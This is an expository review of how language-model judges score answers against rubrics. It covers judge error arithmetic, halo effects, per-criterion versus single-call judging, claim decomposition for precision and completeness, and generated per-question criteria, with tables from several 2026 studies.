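Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and a judge passes 90% of the criteria an answer meets and 20% of those it doesn't. An answer that meets 8 criteria will get, on average, 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 points for those and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points for the other two, or 7.6 in total. An answer that meets 6 will average 5.4 + 0.8 = 6.2. The judge's errors therefore shrink the gap between the two answers from 2 points to an average of 1.4.

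More generally, let a be the share of met criteria that the judge passes and b the share of unmet criteria that it fails. For an answer that meets m of n criteria,

expected score = n(1 − b) + (a + b − 1)m

In the example this is 2 + 0.7m. Every true gap is multiplied by a + b − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. This factor equals twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus 1, so a judge with 85% balanced accuracy shrinks every gap by 30%.

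The judge in the example overrates answers that meet 6 or fewer criteria and underrates those that meet 7 or more. It would therefore look lenient in a weak class and severe in a strong one, and subtracting the same constant from every score wouldn't correct this. With estimates of a and b, a grader can correct the scores on average by subtracting 2 and then dividing by 0.7, but the division also makes the random errors about 1.4 times as large.

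If the judge's errors are independent, they partly cancel. The score of the answer that meets 8 criteria then has a standard deviation of about 1.0 points, smaller than if the errors all occurred together. The judge still scores the answer that meets 6 criteria higher about 10% of the time and ties the two another 16% of the time. With 40 criteria, met in the same proportions, the worse answer scores higher only about 2% of the time.

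Errors with a common cause don't cancel like this. If any two errors have correlation ρ, then n criteria carry only as much averaging power as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this arithmetic to a panel of nine judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and finds that the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. The formula works just as well for criteria. With a correlation of 0.3, ten criteria are worth 2.7 independent ones and forty are worth 3.1, so a longer rubric barely helps. The standard deviation in the ten-criterion example nearly doubles, to about 1.95 points.

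A halo effect is one such common cause, and it can also favour particular kinds of answer. For example, a fluent style might make the judge more lenient, so that it passes 98% of the criteria an answer meets and 40% of those it doesn't. A fluent answer that meets 6 of 10 criteria would then score about 7.5 points on average, almost as many as a plainly written answer that meets 8.

### One call for all the criteria, or one call each

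A judge can return all its verdicts in one call or decide each criterion in a separate call. A single call is cheaper, but later verdicts then depend on the ones the model has already written. The usual argument for separate calls is that they reduce the halo effect, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) links to research on human raters going back to 1920.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 language-model judges on 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each judge scored five competencies in a single call. After a statistical model accounted for essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty, the remaining correlation between a judge's five scores averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Scoring each competency in its own call roughly halved that correlation.

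Judges may show no more halo than people do. On two sets of English essays, the median judge showed less halo than either of the two trained raters who had scored the same traits. An earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for judges and people, suggested that judges show more, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

Criteria in one prompt can also affect each other in ways other than the halo effect. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a model's verdicts when it judges all the criteria in a single call with its verdicts when it judges each criterion alone. The main test uses HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that each have their own list of criteria, limited to ten in this test. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of criteria, but its full set of verdicts matched in only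 36% of conversations. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so randomness explains little of the difference.

On another dataset, a judge gave an answer 3 for comprehension and 3 for factuality when it scored each quality separately, but 4 and 2 when it scored three qualities together. A halo effect would have moved both scores in the same direction.

Judging each criterion in a separate call, rather than all of them in a single call, can raise or lower a model's agreement with GPT-4.1. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1's verdicts slightly more often with separate calls (83.0%, against 81.5% with a single call), but the smaller Qwen3-8B agreed more often with a single call (77.3%, against 72.9% with separate calls). Training Qwen3-8B to make its single-call verdicts match its separate-call verdicts lowered its single-call agreement with GPT-4.1 from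 77.3% to 73.1%. GPT-4.1 is itself only a judge, so human labels would be better evidence.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, present a labelled benchmark called RuVerBench. It contains research reports that average 7,100 tokens and step-by-step records of coding agents that average 49,400. On a fifth of the benchmark, they tested six judges with one criterion per call and with several. For research reports, the differences were small and went both ways. For coding records, every judge lost accuracy once a call held four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. This is likely because the evidence for a single criterion, such as one about tool use, can be scattered over dozens of steps, and the judge has to search for evidence on several criteria at once. Separate calls therefore seem most worthwhile for long answers.

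### Essays and instruction following

Huynh and colleagues tested separate calls and several other changes to rubrics. For essay scoring, they used three prompts from ASAP, a collection of student essays. Prompt 1 asks for an argument, and prompts 4 and 6 ask about a text the students have read. Trained raters gave each essay an overall score, and a companion dataset adds human scores on four or five criteria, such as organization and word choice.

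The instruction-following test used 250 model outputs, five for each of 50 instructions. Three experts had rated each output from 1 to 5 overall and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether every chapter in a list has a description. The essay criteria use graded scales, so only the instruction-following task has yes-or-no verdicts.

The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024. They scored the criteria in one call, in separate calls, and in separate calls with three scored examples and more context about the task. The human scores always came from the original rubrics. The table gives Kendall's tau between the judge's scores and the human scores on the same criteria, averaged over the criteria of each essay prompt.

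| Task | Judge | Single call | Separate calls | Separate calls, examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay prompt 1 | GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Essay prompt 1 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Essay prompt 4 | GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Essay prompt 4 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Essay prompt 6 | GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Essay prompt 6 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
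| Instruction following | GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Instruction following | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The instruction-following rows aren't comparable with the essay rows. When human labels are yes or no, at most half of all pairs contain one yes and one no, so tau can't exceed about 0.71 for a judge whose scores rarely tie.

Separate calls made the biggest difference in instruction following, where both judges were strongly biased towards "yes" in a single call. On the essays, Llama did better with separate calls on 12 of 13 criteria, significantly so on 11. GPT-4o did significantly better on six criteria with separate calls and on four with a single call. Three of those four were at or near the top of their list. A criterion near the top has few earlier verdicts to distort its score, and seeing the whole list may help the judge tell the criteria apart.

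Adding examples and context to the separate calls significantly improved GPT-4o's agreement with human scores on all 13 essay criteria. It significantly improved Llama's agreement on only two, both on prompt 6. On prompt 1, it lowered Llama's tau from 0.547 to 0.529 for organization, from 0.547 to 0.507 for word choice and from 0.559 to 0.523 for sentence fluency. Llama without the examples was already about as close to the human scores on this prompt as GPT-4o with them, so it may have had little to gain. The study changed examples and context together, so its results don't show which of them mattered.

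When Huynh and colleagues cut the original set of examples to three, GPT-4o's agreement in one-pass scoring fell from 0.44 to 0.39 on prompt 1 but rose from 0.63 to 0.64 on prompt 6. Of the two original sets, only the one for prompt 1 included explanations of the examples' scores, so the explanations may be what helped.

Huynh and colleagues also asked whether scores on separate criteria can reproduce the human raters' overall ranking. To rank essays without choosing weights, they used Pareto dominance, under which essay A beats essay B only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. An essay with scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3 therefore doesn't beat one with 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, even though its total is higher, 23 to 16. The rule is even stricter for these judges because their scores were probability-weighted averages, so a deficit of 0.01 on one criterion is enough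 to leave a pair unranked.

Despite this, on prompts 4 and 6 the separate scores with examples and context ranked the essays about as well as the judges' own overall scores, with tau values within 0.02 of each other. On prompt 1 the separate scores did worse, with a tau of 0.40 against 0.44 for GPT-4o and 0.47 against 0.58 for Llama, probably partly because the criteria don't match the overall score. One criterion covers conventions such as spelling and grammar, which raters were told to ignore when giving the overall score.

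The paper suggests that splitting up a rubric helps when the overall rubric is complex. On Prompt 1, which has the most complex overall rubric, GPT-4o agreed with people more closely on four of the five criteria than on the overall score. Llama agreed with people more closely on the overall score than on any criterion, so only GPT-4o's results on this one prompt support the suggestion.

The instruction-following data come closer to testing additive scoring, because the combined score was the share of "yes" verdicts. With separate calls, GPT-4o's share had a tau of 0.47 with the experts' overall ratings, and Llama's had a tau of 0.42. The judges' one-pass scores did better, at 0.54 and 0.47. But the experts' own share of "yes" answers reached only about 0.53 against their overall ratings. Even a judge that reproduced every expert verdict would have done no better than GPT-4o did in one pass,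 so much of the problem lies in the equal weights or in what the questions leave out.

### Autorubric and evidence-grounded scoring

Autorubric combines many common safeguards in one framework. It judges each criterion in a separate call, shuffles the order of the answer options and requires a short written reason for every verdict. Its scored examples contain a balanced mix of verdicts to avoid biasing the judge toward marking criteria as met. The user decides whether a criterion that the judge cannot assess is left out of the score, earns no points, earns part of its points or counts as a failure. Several judges can also vote on each criterion.

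The evidence for these safeguards is mixed. On 819 verdicts from the chemistry exam, five scored examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. A much smaller model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on the same exam reached 86.8%. On CHARM-100, the default safeguards raised accuracy by 3.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. A panel of all three models did worse than Gemini alone (57.1% against 60.4%). Rao and Callison-Burch ran each configuration only once, so the smaller differences may be noise, and they don't recommend a universal set of safeguards.

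*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more tightly controlled procedure called RULERS. A model converts the rubric into a checklist once, and the judge uses that same fixed checklist for every answer. For each item, the judge returns 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites evidence that a program checks against the text. The system averages the item scores into a few trait scores. A regression fitted on 200 human-scored texts then combines the traits, so their weights are based on human scores instead of being fixed as in a plain sum. A further step matches the spread of the results to the spread of human scores.

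With GPT-4o mini as the judge, RULERS had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.71 on argumentative essays, compared with 0.46 for one-pass scoring. Some of that gain comes from the 200 human-scored texts, so Hong and colleagues also calibrated the other methods on them:

| Texts | One-pass, calibrated | Simple checklist, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
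| Essays by learners of English | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Text written from structured data | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

RULERS's advantage on essays is large and remains after the other methods are calibrated, but on the other two tasks it is small enough to be noise. The comparison still favours RULERS, because its regression uses several trait scores, while the other methods were calibrated using only one final score.

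The cited evidence seems to add little to accuracy. Without it, kappa on argumentative essays fell from 0.71 to 0.68, with a standard error of 0.04. The evidence may be more useful to a teacher who wants to check why an essay lost a point.

### How accurate and how strict strong judges are

RuVerBench gives the clearest picture of how well strong judges decide single criteria. It has 2,458 cases, each with one agent output, one criterion and a human verdict. Two groups of annotators labelled every case independently, agreeing on 90.4% of them (a kappa of 0.81), and then resolved the disagreements by rechecking the evidence. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models available in the spring of 2026. These are the balanced accuracies, in percent, of four of the best:

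| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Human annotators, on average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge on each task was about as accurate as the human annotators, even though the annotators' verdicts helped determine the right answers. By the formula above, Gemini, at 94.7%, would preserve about 89% of the true gap between two research reports, and GPT-5.4, at 89.4%, would preserve about 79% of the gap between two coding records. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6% on research reports and would preserve about 3% of the gap. Additive scoring has in fact failed with judges of that size.

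Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were subjective, combined several conditions or couldn't be checked from the available evidence, so everyday rubrics are probably harder to score than theirs. Reliability also varied with the type of criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on criteria about a coding agent's planning but only 72.1% on those about its use of tools.

The judges sometimes accepted partial evidence as meeting a whole criterion, and sometimes added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. Which error was more common depended on the judge and the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records, where it often treated optional steps as compulsory, but more permissive on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was strict on research reports and more permissive on coding records.

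Three of the top judges shared 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding records, which Peng and colleagues call surprisingly low. But if these figures are the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent errors at these accuracies would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. A panel of different judges would therefore remove some errors, but fewer than you'd expect from the number of judges. Repeated votes by a single judge also helped, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five votes.

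Instructions can change how strict a judge is, but they don't reliably improve its accuracy. Telling judges to require that each criterion be met explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy on coding records by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2 points.

Xu and colleagues measured how much a judge's strictness affects pass rates by having three judges score the same saved answers. The answers came from 14 models on 1,471 tasks with about seven criteria each, and an answer passed only if it met every criterion. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. All three judges ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97.

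The judges agreed much less on individual criteria, with kappas between 0.53 and 0.64. The all-or-nothing rule also magnified differences in strictness. By a rough calculation, if one judge passed about two percentage points fewer criteria than another, that would produce the seven-point gap in pass rates, so an additive score would have varied much less from judge to judge.

Larger differences do occur without must-haves. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human average on the 1,000-point scale, and the most severe scored 189 points below it. Their scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.50 and 0.53).

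A judge's strictness can affect some systems' scores more than others. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge reports from three AI research tools against the same 931 weighted criteria. Gemini gave all three tools higher scores than Claude did and ranked them in the same order. But OpenAI's tool led Grok's by 15 percentage points with Gemini as judge and by 4 with Claude.

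## Breaking up the answer or the reference answer

Additive scoring splits only the rubric, but a judge can also split the texts it compares. In candidate-side splitting, the judge breaks the answer being scored (the candidate) into short factual claims and checks each one against the reference answer or another trusted source. In reference-side splitting, the judge breaks the reference answer into claims and checks whether the candidate covers each one. Two-way splitting does both.

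Suppose the question is when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference answer gives 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch, and the candidate answer gives only the 1923 date. If the grader splits the candidate answer into claims, there is only one, and it passes because the reference supports it. If the grader splits the reference answer instead, there are two claims, and the candidate answer is marked incomplete because it covers only one of them.

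Checking the candidate's claims measures precision, and checking the reference's claims measures completeness, also called recall:

precision = supported claims in the candidate / all claims in the candidate

completeness = reference claims the candidate covers / all claims in the reference

Here precision is 1/1 and completeness is 1/2. Even a flawless check of the candidate's claims won't find an omission, because there is no claim to check. Splitting the reference answer finds omissions but misses false additions. If the candidate gave both dates but also wrongly said that the bridge opened in 1950, its completeness would be 2/2, and only its precision of 2/3 would show the error.

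*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) popularized claim-by-claim checking of model output. Min and colleagues had three AI systems write biographies, then split each biography into claims and reported the percentage that Wikipedia supported. The version of ChatGPT they tested scored 58%. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. The measure gives every claim equal weight, and Min and colleagues note that it covers only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts or declining to answer.

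One later fix sets recall to S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported facts in an answer and K is a target number of facts. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that K is hard to choose and that the score doesn't identify what is missing. An answer with K supported but minor facts gets full recall even if it omits the essential one.

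### Four designs compared

A 2026 experiment directly compared splitting the candidate answer, the reference answer or both with using a holistic rubric, which told the judge to consider correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without splitting either text. Each design used a single call, with the same inputs and about equally detailed instructions. The judge returned "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite ran all four designs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran only the holistic design and the one that split the candidate answer.

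The questions came from three datasets: TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; ASQA, whose ambiguous questions have long answers covering several readings; and QAMPARI, whose answers are lists. Each dataset supplied 200 questions with two candidate answers per question, for 400 rows per dataset. One candidate was always an exact copy of the reference, labelled "supported". The second candidate in TruthfulQA was a wrong answer, labelled "unsupported". In ASQA and QAMPARI, the second candidate contained the first half of the benchmark's list of short answers and was labelled "partially supported".

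The judges accepted 94–100% of the exact copies under every design, so most of the difference comes from the other candidates. The table gives the percentage of these candidates that each judge labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Judge | Candidate-side | Holistic | Reference-side | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
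| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 93.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 95.0 | 89.0 | – | – |
| ASQA | Opus 4.6 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 16.0 | 46.5 | 87.0 | 61.0 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5 | 45.5 | 74.5 | 52.0 |
| ASQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0 | 62.0 | – | – |
| QAMPARI | Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 86.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
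| QAMPARI | Gemini Flash Lite | 90.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| QAMPARI | Sonnet 4.6 | 92.5 | 99.0 | – | – |

Over all 400 ASQA rows, the holistic rubric was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate than candidate-side splitting, depending on the judge. Reference-side splitting was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the holistic rubric. The accuracy of two-way splitting was between that of the holistic rubric and reference-side splitting, so listing the candidate's claims as well seems to have made the judges worse at noticing omissions.

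On QAMPARI, the holistic rubric was already close to perfect. On TruthfulQA, splitting the candidate answer did about as well as the holistic rubric with Opus and GPT-4.1, and significantly better with Gemini and Sonnet. You'd expect this, since a misconception is a claim in the candidate answer that the judge can check.

Splitting the reference answer used 28–29% more tokens than the holistic rubric on ASQA and 63–69% more on QAMPARI, where it brought almost no improvement. Splitting the candidate answer also used more tokens than the holistic rubric on both datasets (with GPT-4.1, 65 more per call on ASQA and 256 more on QAMPARI), but slightly fewer on TruthfulQA.

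### How much depends on the labels

These labels favour splitting the reference answer. The main risk of that method is rejecting a good answer for leaving out something unimportant, which can't happen here because every good answer is an exact copy of the reference.

The experimenter also labelled 60 rows by hand, 20 from each dataset. These labels matched the constructed ones on every TruthfulQA and QAMPARI row, but on ASQA the experimenter considered nine of the ten "partially supported" answers fully supported. One question asked when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution. The candidate gave the correct date, 6 December 1865, but lost credit because the reference also covered the amendment's passage, which the question hadn't asked about.

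The hand labels reverse the order of the designs:

| Judge | Labels | Candidate-side | Holistic | Reference-side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Opus 4.6 | By hand | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | By hand | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | By hand | 55 | 53 | 52 |

(Correct verdicts out of 60.)

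The gap between candidate-side splitting and the holistic rubric is only one or two rows, and one person did all the labelling, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts. The nine relabelled rows are more worrying than the reversal because, if they are typical, ASQA mostly tests whether a judge notices missing content that the question may not require. That test suits a grader who wants everything in the reference, but not one who wants a correct reply to the question.

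A further check used 100 answers that Opus and Sonnet wrote to 50 ASQA questions. Each full answer counted as supported and roughly its first third as partially supported, but the cutting program left 25 answers uncut. Out of 200 verdicts each, the three judges got 95, 113 and 123 right with the holistic rubric, 88, 76 and 103 with candidate-side splitting, and 97, 98 and 112 with reference-side splitting. A judge that always replied "supported" would have got 100, so these totals don't rank the designs reliably. With reference-side splitting, though, the judges accepted only 19–36% of the full answers. Some of those answers probably omitted things, but a teacher would want to check that rejection rate before using the method.

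The gap between the holistic rubric and candidate-side splitting persisted across different prompt wordings. On 50 ASQA rows, Opus scored 78% with each of three candidate-side prompts and 88–94% with three holistic ones. Explicitly asking for completeness in one of the candidate-side prompts didn't help, nor did giving the judge more room to write.

The form the judge fills in may matter more than the splitting itself. On the same 50 rows, Opus scored 88% and GPT-4.1 scored 72% with the ordinary holistic form, compared with 78% and 58% with candidate-side splitting. When the experimenter kept the holistic instructions but used the candidate-side output form, with its lists of claims, they scored 80% and 62%. So most of the loss appeared even though the judges had been told not to split the answer, although the sample is small.

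### Finding omissions

Telling a judge to look for omissions may not be enough. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on AI-written notes of medical consultations, using the transcript as the reference. They took correct notes and removed, added or altered one fact. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, counting ties as half, so that 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs that read the note as a whole scored 0.79–0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50–0.63 on omissions.

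Asking for completeness mainly made the judges more likely to flag any note, correct or not. The yes-or-no designs with this instruction flagged 40–42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of correct notes. A pipeline that first listed the transcript's facts and then checked each one against the note flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and only 2.7% of the correct ones. A single call that followed the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. That call needed a reasoning budget, since the same prompt without one had scored only 0.549 on omissions in the paired test.

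The study comes from Composo, the evaluation company that designed the pipeline. Even the better method missed more than 60% of the omissions, and both methods failed when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading.

Dejl and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite about splitting. They compared three ways of finding facts that an answer had left out of its source texts, and checked 50 outputs of each by hand. A pipeline that split both the answer and the sources into isolated statements got 48% of outputs fully right. A method that answered the same questions from each text and compared the answers got 66%, and a single "end-to-end" model call got 88%.

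But the end-to-end call also had to list the covered and missing facts, so it is closer to splitting the reference within one call than to using a holistic rubric. Comparing fragments with fragments failed. For an answer with 10 statements and sources with 20, that pipeline makes 780 separate comparisons, each without the surrounding text. It seems better to split only the reference and let the judge read the whole candidate answer. On a second dataset with longer texts, however, the question-based method did significantly better than the single call with three of the five judge models.

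Splitting the reference answer is also older than language-model judges. In 2003, assessors at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, began checking answers against lists of required facts called nuggets. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) automated this with GPT-4o, which wrote the nuggets from relevant documents and then checked each answer for them. They labelled each nugget "vital" or "okay", and the main score counts only the vital ones. This deals with the 13th Amendment problem if the labels are right.

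The automatic ranking of 45 sets of system outputs by average score had a Kendall's tau of 0.887 with a ranking in which people edited the nuggets (the list of facts) and checked the answers against them. On individual questions, tau averaged only 0.490. Ignoring ties, the two methods disagreed on the order of about 6% of pairs overall but about 25% on a single question. Having people edit the nuggets, which took about an hour per question, raised the single-question figure to 0.662 even though GPT-4o still did the checking. GPT-4o was also stricter than the human assessors, finding full support for 27% of the edited nuggets compared with their 36%, and it gave many more "partial" verdicts. The automatic version is probably good enough for comparing systems, but a person should edit the nuggets before it is used to mark individual answers.

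### When splitting the answer adds errors

Even when only precision matters, splitting the candidate answer doesn't reliably help. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) found that splitting tended to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitting method raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak checker, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of the stronger MiniCheck from 80.0% to 71.1%.

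Finer splits also did worse. On longer ChatGPT responses, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 65.3% with no splitting, 67.3% with a method that produced about five claims per response, and 57.9% with FActScore's method, which produced almost nine. Asking a model to find and repair faults in the FActScore split raised accuracy to 67.0%. The faults included vague pronouns, repeated claims and lost logical connections. For example, "the patient recovered because he took the drug" might be split into "the patient took the drug" and "the patient recovered", which can both be true when the original is false.

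Models rarely seem to misquote a response outright when they split it into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses, which found one factual error and 13 claims that readers couldn't understand out of context. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes still splitting each claim into pieces, but judging each piece again with the full claim in view.

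The rule for combining verdicts can also cause errors. If an answer passes only when every claim does, the claims act like must-have criteria, and one wrong verdict can fail a correct answer. *DecMetrics* (2025) attributes a slight fall in accuracy after splitting to this rule. Reporting the percentage of supported claims, as FActScore does, avoids the problem.

Splitting helps most when a sentence contains several facts and the checker has evidence for each. *CREDENCE* (2026), using a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter checker, reports a gain of 0.2 points on claims that were already simple and 25.8 points on dense scientific ones. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised macro-F1 by 0.06 when each sub-claim came with its own evidence. Without such evidence, splitting did not help on two other datasets, and macro-F1 fell by 0.07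 on one of them.

Splitting can also change the standard a judge applies. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) compared holistic prompts with claim-by-claim checks in a single GPT-4.1 mini call, using about 476 human-labelled samples per rubric from the job site Indeed. Accuracy rose by between 0.2 and 10 points on four rubrics. On two others, where the checks were stricter than the labels, it fell from 95.6% to 82.1% and from 100% to 91.4%. Qi and colleagues attribute the falls to outdated labels, and a review confirmed 67 such labels. But the two falls together represent roughly 105 verdicts, so outdated labels can explain only part of them.

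*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out that a flat list of facts, whether taken from the answer or the reference answer, loses their order and grouping, so a laboratory procedure with all the right steps in the wrong order could get full marks for both precision and completeness. Rubrics for such answers need a separate criterion for the order of the steps.

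## Criteria generated for each question

The nuggets that GPT-4o extracted for TREC questions are a simple form of generated criteria. A model can also write fuller criteria that cover reasoning, safety or what an answer should refuse. This makes it practical to have a separate rubric for every question, since experts take a long time to write rubrics by hand. But it also adds a source of error, because a judge that applies every criterion correctly will still give the wrong score if the criteria are wrong.

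### From question to criteria to score

A model writes the criteria from the question, sometimes also using a reference answer, source material or sample answers. A judge, often the same model, then applies the criteria.

*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, gives an example of a generated checklist for a question about what ATP does in muscle contraction. The official answer is that ATP provides the energy to separate the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. The checklist has three criteria: the answer says that ATP provides energy, mentions the separation of the cross-bridges, and names actin and myosin. Each criterion is a fair reading of the official answer, but because the criteria have equal weight, an answer that meets only the first and third scores 6.67 out of 10 without saying what the energy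 is for.

The model can write score levels instead of a checklist, as in the Alcalá study's adaptive method, which derives them from a single reference answer. Levels can express how requirements interact. For example, they could limit an answer without the cross-bridges to at most 1 out of 4, which a plain sum of points can't do. Checklists are easier for a teacher to review because each item makes sense by itself, while reviewing levels requires the teacher to imagine how borderline answers would be scored.

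If a model lacks information about what a question is meant to test, it can generate sensible criteria that test something else, in either format. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), a study of scoring short student answers, compares human-written rubrics with generated ones. On one dataset, ALICE-LP, the human rubrics were based on the number of scientific questions and whether there was variation. The generated rubrics emphasised depth of understanding, which the exercise wasn't marking, and particular biological concepts. In most settings, they gave worse results than the human rubrics on one of the dataset's test splits.

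### What the model sees when it writes the criteria

If the model writes the criteria from the question alone, the same standard applies to every answer, and a teacher can correct the criteria before grading starts. But the criteria tend to be generic and can't contain knowledge the model lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates how a missing criterion leaves a factual error unchecked and a vague one lets an incorrect answer pass.

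A reference answer or course text gives the model some of the knowledge it lacks, but ties the criteria to one way of answering. Criteria that people wrote for similar questions show the model how specific to be and what experts care about, but this approach requires a library of such criteria, and the model may copy requirements that don't apply to the new question.

Sample answers show which mistakes people or models actually make. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, collect five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one. For each criterion, they calculate

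edge = pass rate of the stronger model's answers − pass rate of the weaker model's answers

If four of the five stronger answers and one of the three weaker ones meet a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. A criterion that every answer meets has an edge of 0 and can't separate them. The system drafts five lists of criteria, keeps the one with the highest average edge, adds missing requirements, and removes criteria that have an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive answer could meet. On average, the resulting scores ranked model answers 9% closer to the ranking from expert criteria than the best competing method's scores did.

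This procedure assumes that the stronger model gives the better answer to each question. Suppose only the stronger model attempts a difficult step and gets it wrong. A criterion that catches this mistake would have a negative edge, so the system could delete it even though a grader needs it.

A model can also write criteria based on how the two answers being compared differ. This avoids wasting criteria on qualities that both answers share. But the criteria then depend on which answers are paired, so the same answer might be judged on tone in one comparison and on accuracy in the next. If the model also knows which answer people preferred, it may write criteria that just justify that choice. These criteria can work for choosing between two answers, but students in a class need to be graded against the same criteria.

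### RubricBench: the same judges with different criteria

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the source of the criteria matters. They kept 1,147 difficult pairs from three datasets in which people had already picked the better of two answers. A pair could qualify for any of three reasons: the instruction had several requirements, some unstated; an answer reached a plausible result through faulty reasoning; or the worse answer looked better, for example by being at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident.

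Annotators then wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing either answer. They included unstated requirements, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people. Two annotators wrote separate lists for each instruction, and a senior reviewer merged them, usually into four to six criteria.

Each judge picked the better of two answers under three conditions: with no criteria, with criteria it had written from the instruction, and with the human criteria. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with the human preference. Guessing would give 50%.

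| Judge | No criteria | Own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

DeepSeek gained 19 points from its own criteria, but the other judges gained 1.6 to 6.5. Replacing a judge's own criteria with human ones added another 22 to 28 points.

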